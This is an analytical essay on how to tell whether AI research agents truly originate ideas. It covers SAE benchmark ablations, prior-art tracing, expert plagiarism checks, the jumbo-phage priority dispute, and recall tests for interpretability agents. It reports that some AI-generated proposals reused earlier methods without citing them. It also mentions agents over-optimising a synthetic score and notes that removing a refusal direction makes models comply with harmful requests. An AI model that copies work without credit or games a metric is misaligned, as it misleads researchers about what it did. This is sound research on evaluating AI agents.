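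Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows that optimising a score can be productive, but that much depends on which score is used. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* provides synthetic data with known features, which lets researchers check how many an SAE has recovered. It also reproduces a problem seen in real models, where an SAE that reconstructs the activations better may not have better features. An agent that optimised reconstruction could therefore keep improving its score without getting closer to the features people care about.

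In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher gave Claude this benchmark and left it running overnight. The F1 score, which combines how many true features the SAE detects with how often its detections are correct, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day with "occasional input" from the researcher, it reached 0.97. Claude had found a 2010 dictionary-learning paper that the researcher didn't know and adapted its algorithm as an encoder.

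The last two points should not be credited to the person, because the second day also gave Claude more time and no run continued without the input. Runs can also differ a lot. Bussmann reports that his own team of Claude agents found a different solution to the same task and reached 0.989. The original post tentatively attributes much of the improvement to Claude over-optimising for one synthetic model, and describes a plan to test on a set of models with different properties.

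An ablation could separate these possibilities. One design keeps the question fixed ("make an SAE recover the underlying features"), lets the agent choose the workflow, and removes the other forms of guidance step by step. The order of removal matters because a specific idea also gives the agent a direction and may include something from the literature.

| Arm | Specific idea | Direction | Literature survey | Metric | Comparison |
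|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full guidance |
| B | Placebo | Yes | Yes | Yes | A − B: effect of the idea |
| C | Placebo | No | Yes | Yes | B − C: effect of the direction |
| D | Placebo | No | No | Yes | C − D: effect of the survey |
| E | Placebo | No | Yes | No | C − E: effect of the metric |

The team would create eight synthetic models for development, with different numbers of features and different correlations between them, and run every arm once on each, for a total of 40 runs with the same number of experiments in each. The team would then test the final SAE designs on several other synthetic models that no agent had seen. Because every arm uses the same eight models, the team can compare two arms by subtracting their scores on each model, which removes the variation from some models being harder than others. If those differences had a standard deviation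 of 0.02, the 95% interval would be about ±0.017, just narrow enough to detect a gain like the one from 0.95 to 0.97.

The agents in arm D would have no survey and no web access, but they might still have learned the 2010 paper's content in training. The difference between C and D would therefore measure the value of having the literature at hand rather than its full value.

Arm E would test the conceptual step that the two AAR studies left to people. Its agents would get the question and the data but no F1 score. Each would propose a measure of success, freeze it and then try to improve its results on that measure. The team would calculate F1 only at the end. If the final F1 scores matched those in arm C, the agents would have found a measure that tracks feature recovery without being told how to score it. If the agents chose reconstruction error and their F1 scores stalled, the metric would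 have been a large part of the human contribution.

*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower bound, meaning that a design that fails on its synthetic data is unlikely to work elsewhere, while one that passes may still fail on a real language model. Arm E would also have no hidden F1 score on a real model, because there are no known features to compare with. The team could mix the agents' proposed metrics with metrics written by people, hide who wrote each one, and ask interpretability researchers which they would adopt. It could then check whether a high score on each metric predicts a useful result that nobody optimised for, such as how reliably the features steer the model on new prompts. People would still have to decide that steering was the right thing to check.

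## Tracing where an idea first appeared

Agents that match a researcher's results without being given her idea may still be using ideas that other people published years ago. A provenance record and a rerun can both fail to show this, because they cover only what happened inside the project. To find out where an idea first appeared, somebody has to search for earlier versions elsewhere, as a patent examiner searches for earlier inventions.

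### A search in five steps

The search starts with a description of the idea's mechanism that leaves out the name the agent gave it. Suppose an agent proposes "positional leakage" to explain why a truthfulness probe fails on long prompts. If nobody has used that phrase before, a search for it will find nothing, even if the idea is well known. A better description is that a linear classifier trained on short texts partly learns the direction in which the model stores a token's position, so its score drifts when the same sentence appears later in a prompt. A researcher can then search separately for the cause, the location in the model and the prediction.

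The next step is to search papers, code and forums from before 3 March. Much interpretability research appears first in blog posts and notebooks, so searching journals and conferences is not enough. The searcher should also try the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, because a statistician might describe the same failure as confounding, without mentioning probes or tokens. Keeping a list of the queries lets other people see what the search didn't cover.

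The third step is to search everything the agent received: its standing instructions, the starting code, any literature survey, its stored memory and the web pages it opened. A match here affects the judgment about origin. If the hypothesis was in the briefing, it is not AI-originated, however well the agent tested it. A match in the wider literature shows only that the idea isn't new, since the agent may have reached it independently.

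Some earlier work is unpublished, so the searcher should then ask specialists whether they have seen or tried the idea. The specialists should see the description of the mechanism without learning who proposed it. Any who say yes should supply dated evidence, such as a draft or a slide, because people easily convince themselves they had an idea before they heard it.

The last step is to grade the closest match:

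- **Same idea.** A competent researcher could follow the earlier source to the same claim or method without further invention.
- **Known parts, newly combined.** Every important part has an earlier source, but no source found puts them together.
- **Same theme.** The earlier work has the same aim or vocabulary but a different mechanism.

If the search finds nothing, the right entry is "no match found", which is a weaker claim than "new". Suppose half of an agent's ideas have an earlier source, and a search finds such sources 70% of the time. An idea with no match still has a 23% chance of having an earlier source (0.15 / 0.65). A second search of the same quality would lower this to about 8%, but only if the two searches tend to miss different things.

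### Four methods from the weak-to-strong agents

The weak-to-strong study is a good test of the procedure because Wen and colleagues published a summary and pseudocode for several of the agents' methods. They describe most of the ideas as intuitive but call one, overlap density, "alien". Their post doesn't trace the methods to earlier work, so the grades below come from comparing the summaries with the papers that introduced the terms.

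The scores below are PGRs on the chat task, in which the student learns from the weak teacher's labels for pairs of responses, A and B.

Contrast-consistent search with evolution strategies scored 0.93. The method shows the student each pair of responses in both orders and trains a probe on its activations without labels. Training rewards the probe for confident, consistent outputs, so that if it ranks response A higher in one order, it also ranks A higher in the other. This produces a direction but doesn't show which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher more often. It then gives more weight to training examples where the probe and teacher agree, and much less to the rest.

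After one ordinary pass of training, the method makes a random change to some of the student's weights and also tries the opposite change. It moves the weights towards whichever does better on 200 unlabelled examples, then repeats the process. The score for a change is the average of

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|

where *p* is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and *p*′ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. If *p* = 0.9 and *p*′ = 0.2, the student prefers A both times and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both are 0.9, the student simply prefers whatever comes first, and the score falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

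Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), an influential interpretability paper. They trained a probe on pairs of opposite statements to minimise

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to a statement and its opposite. The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. The agent's probe is the same idea applied to preferences. Evolution strategies are decades old, and in 2017 Salimans, Ho and colleagues used them, with the same paired changes, to train neural networks that played games and controlled simulated robots.

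The method is best graded as a new combination of known parts. Even in that combination, the agent's score for a change rewards the same two properties as the 2022 formula, consistency and confidence, though it measures them on the student's answers instead of a probe's. Someone who searched only for the method's name would find where the probe came from but could easily miss the score's debt to the 2022 formula.

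**EM posterior**, which scored 0.78, allows for the teacher sometimes being wrong. It first estimates how likely A is to be better from the untrained student's preferences under several prompt wordings, with A and B in both orders. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where its confidence is low. Suppose the student's preferences suggest a 60% chance that A is better, and on examples of this kind the teacher chooses A 80% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. If the teacher chooses A, Bayes' rule raises the chance that A is better to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16) = 75%. The student trains on these revised probabilities, its new predictions replace the original estimate, and the cycle repeats.

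EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for this kind of alternation. Dawid and Skene used it in 1979 to estimate how often each doctor was wrong when nobody knew the correct answer. In 2010, Raykar, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier while estimating the labellers' reliability, so that its predictions helped to correct the labels. In the same year, Yan, Rosales and colleagues let a labeller's reliability vary from one example to another. Together these papers cover the core of the agent's method. The agent's version starts from a language model's answers to several prompts, which the earlier researchers didn't have. A competent researcher could adapt their methods to this setting without much invention, so "same idea" is a fair grade for the core.

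Overlap density scored 0.75. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the student already organises the data. It adds up four signals: whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the student's activations, whether examples with similar activations have the same label, how many similar examples there are, and whether the teacher was moderately confident. Very high confidence counts against an example, on the theory that the teacher may be using a shortcut.

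The term already had a precise meaning in research on weak-to-strong supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), Shin, Cooper and Sala used it for the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard pattern that only the strong model can learn. The weak model uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them. Shin and colleagues also used the measure to choose training data.

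The agent's four signals don't test whether an example contains two patterns, so the method shares only a theme and a name with the 2024 paper. Its parts have other precedents, such as Wilson's 1972 proposal that a classifier should drop training examples whose nearest neighbours have a different label. Wen and colleagues may have meant that nobody would have thought of this particular combination of signals, which could be true, but the individual signals are familiar.

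Epiplexity, which scored 0.62, measures how much the student's loss on an example falls between the first and last time the student trains on it. The method treats a large fall as a sign that the example contains something learnable and a small fall as a sign of noise. It then softens the labels of the lowest-ranked 40% of examples towards even odds.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues coined the word "epiplexity" in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They can estimate this amount from how the loss falls during training. Their measure describes a whole dataset, while the agent's describes a single example. The difference matters because a network's loss on a single example also falls when it memorises a wrong label. In *Dataset Cartography* (2020), Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues had already sorted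 examples by how a model's predictions change during training.

| Method | Closest earlier work | What the agent's version adds | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with evolution strategies (0.93) | Burns and colleagues; Salimans and colleagues | Trains the student itself to be consistent and confident | Known parts, newly combined |
| EM posterior (0.78) | Dawid and Skene; Raykar and colleagues; Yan and colleagues | Uses answers to several prompts as the starting estimate | Same idea at the core |
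| Overlap density (0.75) | Shin and colleagues; Wilson | Combines four signals into a score for each example | Same theme as the named concept; known parts, newly combined |
| Epiplexity (0.62) | Finzi and colleagues; Swayamdipta and colleagues | Uses the fall in loss to decide how far to soften a label | Same theme as the named concept; known parts, newly combined |

None of the four looks like a new concept. Somebody may even have published one of the combinations already, in which case its grade should be "same idea". A researcher who knows the literature on noisy labels would find closer matches than these. The grades don't measure how valuable each combination was. If the probe alone would have scored 0.9, the evolution strategies added very little, and only an ablation could show that.

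The comparison also can't show where the agents got the parts. People gave one team vague directions, such as reweighting the training data, that would lead naturally to some of these methods. All the agents had code for four published baselines, and one of these, unsupervised elicitation, already trained the student on its own judgments.

The word "epiplexity" appeared in print in January 2026, a month before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agents, so the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. The agent probably encountered the word during the project, in a search result, a file or the direction it was given. Wen and colleagues may also have named the method themselves when they wrote it up. Wen and colleagues note that such agents record every dead end by default, so someone with access to the logs should be able to tell which happened by finding the first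 entry that contains the word and reading what came just before it.

### Agents that settled on published techniques

Chen and colleagues did something similar to tracing on a much larger scale in the August 2026 study of ten alignment failures. They pooled all 1,601 short papers the agents had written about their methods and sorted the papers by technique. They found that, within each failure, the agents converged on one training method already established in the dominant literature.

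On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers that did not give in to the user, following a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from imitating example answers to preference optimisation once it scored better, but both techniques were already well known.

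In their work on jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with refusal-direction editing, a technique from interpretability. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its activations. They found it by subtracting activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones, the same kind of subtraction that produced the sleeper-agent probe. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The agents used this finding to train safer models, but people had supplied the question, the concept and the evidence.

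Two methods can use the same technique and differ in how they construct the data or balance competing objectives. Some of those details may be original, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 98% of the methods were copies. The ban on copying a stronger model's answers also pushed the agents towards this technique, since training the model on its own answers was an obvious alternative.

Each agent read the shared literature survey and searched the web again before proposing anything, so it could have found these techniques in either place. Someone following the five steps would therefore probably find the technique in the agent's own files, and could credit it to the literature without having to work out what the model remembered.

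The agents also had to cite at least five references in each short paper. This makes tracing much easier, although a reference shows only that the agent knew of the cited paper by the time it wrote its own. The agent might have thought of the method first and looked for related work afterwards, as people often do.

### Experts who looked for copying

AI-generated research doesn't always cite its sources. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarised and to search for the originals. In earlier studies, experts had rated proposals for novelty without suspecting plagiarism. In the largest of these, by Si and colleagues, they judged AI-generated proposals more novel than human-written ones.

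The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new proposals, using Si and colleagues' code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked participants for their areas of expertise, generated proposals on 12 topics, and had each topic's expert assess three proposals. The other 14 were four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist, all of which AI researchers had already presented publicly as examples. The experts could count only sources from before May 2024, so that the model could not have produced the idea first.

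They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed elements from two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

After these checks, seven documents scored 5 and five scored 4, together 24% of the documents. Six more scored 4 or 5, but nobody could reach the source authors to confirm those scores. Including them would bring the share to 36%. None of these documents acknowledged its sources. Confirmed matches were more common among the public examples (five of 14, or 36%) than among the new proposals (seven of 36, or 19%), although these numbers are too small to show a reliable difference. Two of the four public proposals from Si and colleagues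 had a confirmed match, so experts can find a proposal novel even when it has a close predecessor.

The confirmation step clearly mattered, since Gupta and Pruthi's results imply that source authors assessed 18 claims and that six ended with a score of 3 or lower. Experts told to find plagiarism will sometimes see it where the resemblance is loose. The source authors are not neutral either, since it is flattering to learn that a machine copied your work. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a probable lower bound because the experts had limited time. But all 50 documents were AI-generated, so the figure doesn't show how many human-written proposals would pass the same check.

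A score of 4 also means something different for origin than for plagiarism. Using other people's methods without credit is misconduct even if the combination is new. In tracing origin, though, a mixture of two or three earlier works may count as "known parts, newly combined", and the agent might deserve credit for the combination. The seven documents that scored 5 are much harder to defend as AI-originated, because the earlier papers already contained the whole method.

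Si and colleagues' system had its own check for plagiarism. A language model wrote search queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, until it had collected 100 papers or made ten attempts. It narrowed the results to the ten most relevant papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the proposal with each one. The system discarded a proposal if any paper was substantially similar. The check removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document that scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

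Two features of the check probably explain many of the failures. The model based its queries on the proposal, so if the proposal described an old method in new words, the search would tend to return papers that used the new words. The check then compared the proposal with one paper at a time, so if a proposal took half its method from each of two papers, neither would look similar enough. Someone tracing an idea can avoid the first problem by searching for the mechanism using several sets of terms, and the second by splitting the idea into parts and searching for each one.

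Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on proposals whose sources they knew. They chose 480 papers and had GPT-4o paraphrase each one into a proposal designed to escape detection. Some of the detectors were language models, and they gave some of these the original paper along with the proposal, to distinguish failing to find the source from failing to recognize it. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, they tested OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning as well as by keyword, and Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service. They judged the detectors inadequate, even though each paraphrased proposal came from a single paper and should have been easier to catch than a real proposal with several sources.

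These results come from language-processing research and a 2024 model. Newer agents search the web and, like those in the August study, can be required to cite what they use, so their rate of undisclosed copying may be lower. Automatic checks could do even worse in interpretability, because much of the work is in posts and notebooks that academic databases don't cover. But the field is small enough for a few specialists to know a large share of it, so asking them is worthwhile.

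### Sources that a literature search would miss

Even a perfect literature search can mislead if the most important source was something people gave the system. In 2025, Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a system that generates research hypotheses, had reached in two days a conclusion that took José Penadés's team at Imperial College London years. The team wanted to know how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system's top hypothesis was that these pieces acquire tails from a range of viruses, which the team had found but not yet published.

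However, *New Scientist* reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails to spread. At the time, the team assumed that the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. The system went beyond that limit, which is a real step but much smaller than inventing the whole hypothesis. It also offered four other hypotheses. Penadés said that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That one is a better candidate for an AI-originated idea, although it too could have an earlier source.

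A dispute in September 2026 was harder to resolve because the possible source was private. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describes the system, whose function is still unknown, in jumbo phages, which are large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

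The agents received a fairly broad task with some guidance. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the instruction to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that the scientists also supplied five examples of these enzymes. The agents wrote their own software to search the databases. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed the repeats in the raw DNA, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. People then reviewed its report and did the laboratory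 tests.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to Anthropic, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the row of repeats and the additional protein. Separating what was known from what was new makes the claim possible to check, because an earlier source that mentions only the enzyme would not contradict it.

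Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group calls them "jumbotrons". He told the *New York Times* that the group had identified both the repeats and the associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published this work, but Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about jumbotrons. He had also analysed the data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used to show that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats.

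Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

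Mestre's dated drafts could settle who was first, if an independent biologist compared his DNA sequences and description of the repeats with Anthropic's. The *New York Times* reviewed his messages, figures and conversations with Claude, and found that Claude seemed to have been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application that covers the enzymes he found. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so this one may have been public before Anthropic's project began. If it describes the repeats as well as the enzymes, the public record alone would disprove Anthropic's claim to priority.

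Even if Mestre's work came first, it may not have influenced Claude. To establish influence, an outside auditor would need to search the training data for text and sequences from his drafts and check how Anthropic handled the data from his account. Testing what the model can answer without access to any databases would also help. Anthropic's denial could be accurate, but only the company can currently verify it, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

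It is easier to investigate whether people guided the agents to the answer, because Anthropic has all the relevant records. It could publish the full prompts, the five example enzymes and any files the agents could read. If one of the examples came from a jumbo phage, or if the instructions mentioned repeats or neighbouring genes, the agents had a much narrower search than the announcement implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People with that much expertise can unintentionally put a lot of it into a short prompt. The biologists also decided which of the agents' reports to follow up in the laboratory.

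To support the claim that Claude noticed the repeats for itself, Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which it examines the DNA directly and recognises that the repeats are unusual. They also used interpretability methods to identify signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute Claude's behaviour to these signals. This is good evidence that Claude could detect the pattern from the data, and it makes simple recitation less likely. However, a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts that such repeats were interesting would also need to detect them and might have the same signals, so the signals don't explain why Claude considered the repeats worth reporting.

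To help separate these explanations, researchers could give the same prompts, examples and databases to a model whose training ended before Mestre's group identified the repeats. If that model also reported the system, Claude wouldn't have needed his drafts to find it. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because an older model might be less capable. Researchers could also replace the five examples with five other reverse transcriptases chosen at random and see whether Claude still found the repeats.

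If the audit found no trace of Mestre's work and the prompts were as general as Anthropic says, recognising the repeats would count as an AI-originated contribution within Anthropic's project. It would still not be new if Mestre's drafts describe the same system, because his group would have recognised it first.

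## Testing whether the model remembered the idea

In the phage dispute, outsiders cannot check whether Claude had seen the repeats before, because the possible source was private. With a published interpretability finding, the model has very probably seen the source, so reproducing the finding does not show that the agent could have discovered it independently.

An agent might arrive at a published explanation by recalling it from training, by making an informed guess from the wording of the task and general knowledge of how such models work, or by inferring it from experiments. The write-up may look the same in each case, so researchers have to change the conditions and see whether the answer changes.

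| Change | If the agent recalls | If it guesses | If it infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no experiments | Still right, with details such as head numbers | Right in outline | No basis for an answer |
| Scramble the experimental results | No change | No change | Gets worse |
| Use an unpublished task of a familiar type | Fails | Right in outline | Still right |
| Retrain the studied model so that other heads do the job | Names the old heads | Right in outline | Names the new heads |

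An agent can also combine recall with experiment. It might remember the kinds of component that researchers have found in other circuits, then run an experiment to decide which kind it is looking at. It would then be using a concept from the literature to form a hypothesis based on the experimental evidence.

### An agent that explains known circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that people had already explained. In one of the six tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". According to the published account, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, while "S-inhibition" heads stop them from copying the repeated name. The other tasks were IOI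 in a second model, completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned, forming acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit. It could look at which words a head attends to, translate a component's output into vocabulary words, or replace that output with one from another prompt to see how the prediction changed. In each round it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments, often with prompts of its own. To test whether one head responded specifically to people, for example, it wrote a sentence in which a company sends a client a proposal. Claude then grouped the components by function. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of the human descriptions for that circuit.

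Over three runs of every task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Haklay and colleagues call its performance competitive, although it did not consistently match the human analyses. They also tried a single pass, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and explained each component without running more. The single pass did about as well as the agent. The fixed results may already have contained enough evidence, or both systems may have relied on the same memory.

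The scoring may also be too coarse to show a difference, because the judge chooses from only two to seven descriptions. The year task has two, one for all eight attention heads and one for all four MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately), so anyone could sort the components by type without an experiment. In the box task, 40 of the 64 listed heads are "value fetchers", so a system that gave every head this label would be right 62% of the time. A score on either task means little unless compared with these baselines.

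### What Claude already knew

To test for recall, Haklay and colleagues named the IOI circuit, gave one example sentence, and asked Claude to list the heads and their roles without tools or web access. Claude correctly listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. It also made errors in its reproduction even though it effectively knew the answer, so errors are not evidence that a model is working without memory.

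Specific errors can be informative, though. When Claude listed the circuit from memory, it put head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2) in two groups, but the original paper lists it in only one. If an agent repeated a mistake like this after its own experiments had contradicted it, that would be good evidence of recall.

When asked several times about the box task, Claude always said that it did not know the circuit. It still guessed an account broadly like the published one, in which early heads link objects to boxes, middle heads store the links, and late heads look up the right box and copy its object. The guess left out a more specific finding, that some heads pass along the *position* of the right object and others use it to fetch the object. A judge would reward this guess unless the judge required the detail about position. Haklay and colleagues published transcripts for these two tasks. They say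 that Claude could often infer plausible roles in others too, partly because researchers have documented so few kinds of behaviour that there are few options to guess from.

They then tested on IOI whether the explanations depended on the experiments, by replacing each result with

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

where *α* ran from 0 to 1. Accuracy barely changed at low noise but fell substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, for both the agent and the single pass. Claude was therefore not simply looking up head numbers in its memory.

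The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary" and 2% to each of ten other words. At *α* = 0.5, "Mary" and the word that receives the shuffled peak each get 41%. But the real peak falls on the recipient's name in every prompt, while the shuffled one moves around. An agent that compares prompts could still find the pattern, so good performance at this level does not have to come from memory.

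The fall at high noise does not rule out a subtler kind of recall. Claude may have needed the data to recognise a name mover, but recognised it only because it had read about name movers. Researchers could retrain GPT-2 Small from a different random start, so that different heads would probably perform the same functions. If an agent still named the old heads, it would be relying on memory. Finding the new ones would show that it can apply the concept to evidence, but not that it could have invented the concept.

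### When the human explanation is doubtful

Some disagreements with the literature counted against the agent even though the literature may have been wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of varied text and found that the head attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. The head might behave more consistently on IOI prompts, so the label could still be right for that task.

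The value fetchers in the box task are a clearer case. These heads should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. In a check of 500 examples, head 15.5 attended most strongly to the right object in 90% of them, but head 14.13 did so in only 2% and head 24.5 in 17%. Head 24.5's output also favoured a wrong object in 66% of examples. An agent could lose marks for describing heads 14.13 and 24.5 accurately.

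Doubtful labels are useful for detecting recall. If an agent's experiments contradict a published label, the agent is probably relying on the evidence if it rejects the label and on the literature if it repeats it. A benchmark could include some labels that its designers know to be wrong and check whether the agent repeats them.

### Scoring explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that does not need a human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change what the model predicts. The researchers swap the part of each head that decides where to attend (KQ), then separately the part that decides what to write (OV), and define the distance between the heads as

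½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the predicted probabilities of the next word. It is zero if nothing changes. For each head, they compare the average distance *a* to heads in its own group with the average distance *b* to heads in the nearest other group, and calculate (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, this gives 0.5. The score for a grouping is the average over all its heads.

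| Task | Model | Components | Random groups | Human groups | Agent (mean) | Single pass (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

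Both systems beat random grouping on all five tasks, but the human groups were clearly better on most of them. Individual runs varied a lot, and on acronyms the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the human groups. The score measures only whether the right heads are together, so a grouping can score perfectly even if all its explanations are wrong. It also does not detect recall, because an agent that remembered the human groups for IOI would score 0.21 without running an experiment.

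### Models whose training ends before the discovery

The most direct way to prevent recall is to make sure the model never had the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) proposes that an AI system makes a discovery when it goes beyond its own starting knowledge, even if people already know the result. To apply this standard to a rediscovery, researchers need to establish what the model knew at the start.

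Telling a modern model to forget later ideas is not enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that models instructed to write as if they lived in an earlier period were unconvincing, and it calls training on text from that period the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, the training text was 260 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. A model like this may fail to reach a later discovery because it is too weak.

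Knowledge from after the cutoff can still leak into such a model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking models trained on historical text about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is evidence of a leak, but a model may also have learned about earlier events from modern accounts in its data, and its correct answers about those events would not reveal this. Modern accounts would be the biggest problem in a test of discovery, since a later description of an old experiment often includes what the experiment turned out to mean.

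Researchers can test a modern model on interpretability findings that appeared after its cutoff. A model with a 1930 cutoff would not work, because the networks did not exist then. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used post-cutoff findings to test models in two other fields. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer in a test set from after the model's cutoff.

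The models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this with a result from statistics, that the share of one-off items in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. A model trained on such data gives more probability to statements it has never met, which include both discoveries and falsehoods. If the model's plausible new statements are true with average probability *γ*, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among them is

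*γ* / (1 − *γ*)

With *γ* = 0.1, the model produces one discovery for every nine plausible falsehoods. If it made 20 independent proposals, it would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including a correct one, even if it could not tell which one it was, so a test of discovery has to count the wrong answers too.

A model may have access to a finding even if it was published after the model's training cutoff. Developers may add newer text in later stages of training, and an agent with web access can find the answer directly. The finding may also have appeared elsewhere before the paper, so anyone relying on the paper's date would first have to trace its first appearance.

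### Unlearning a result and deriving it again

Waiting for new findings limits the choice of test cases. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing an old finding from a trained model and asking the model to derive it again. Researchers first list the finding's "forget-closure": every statement and paraphrase of the finding, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it. They then train the model to lose all of this and check that it is gone. Finally, they give the model basic tools and axioms, and an external program verifies the model's output.

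One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a text without going back over letters it has already read. The model would unlearn the algorithm, along with explanations and code for it, then try to devise an efficient search method that passes hidden tests. Yang suggests the model might reason about "prefix functions", but the prefix function is the table that makes the algorithm efficient, so a prompt that mentioned it would give away the main idea.

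Yang's paper reports no experiments. Some existing unlearning methods only suppress an answer, so a suitable prompt or a little further training brings it back. Yang would test for this by asking the model about paraphrases of the finding and related facts, searching its activations for traces of the finding, and trying to restore the finding with a small amount of training.

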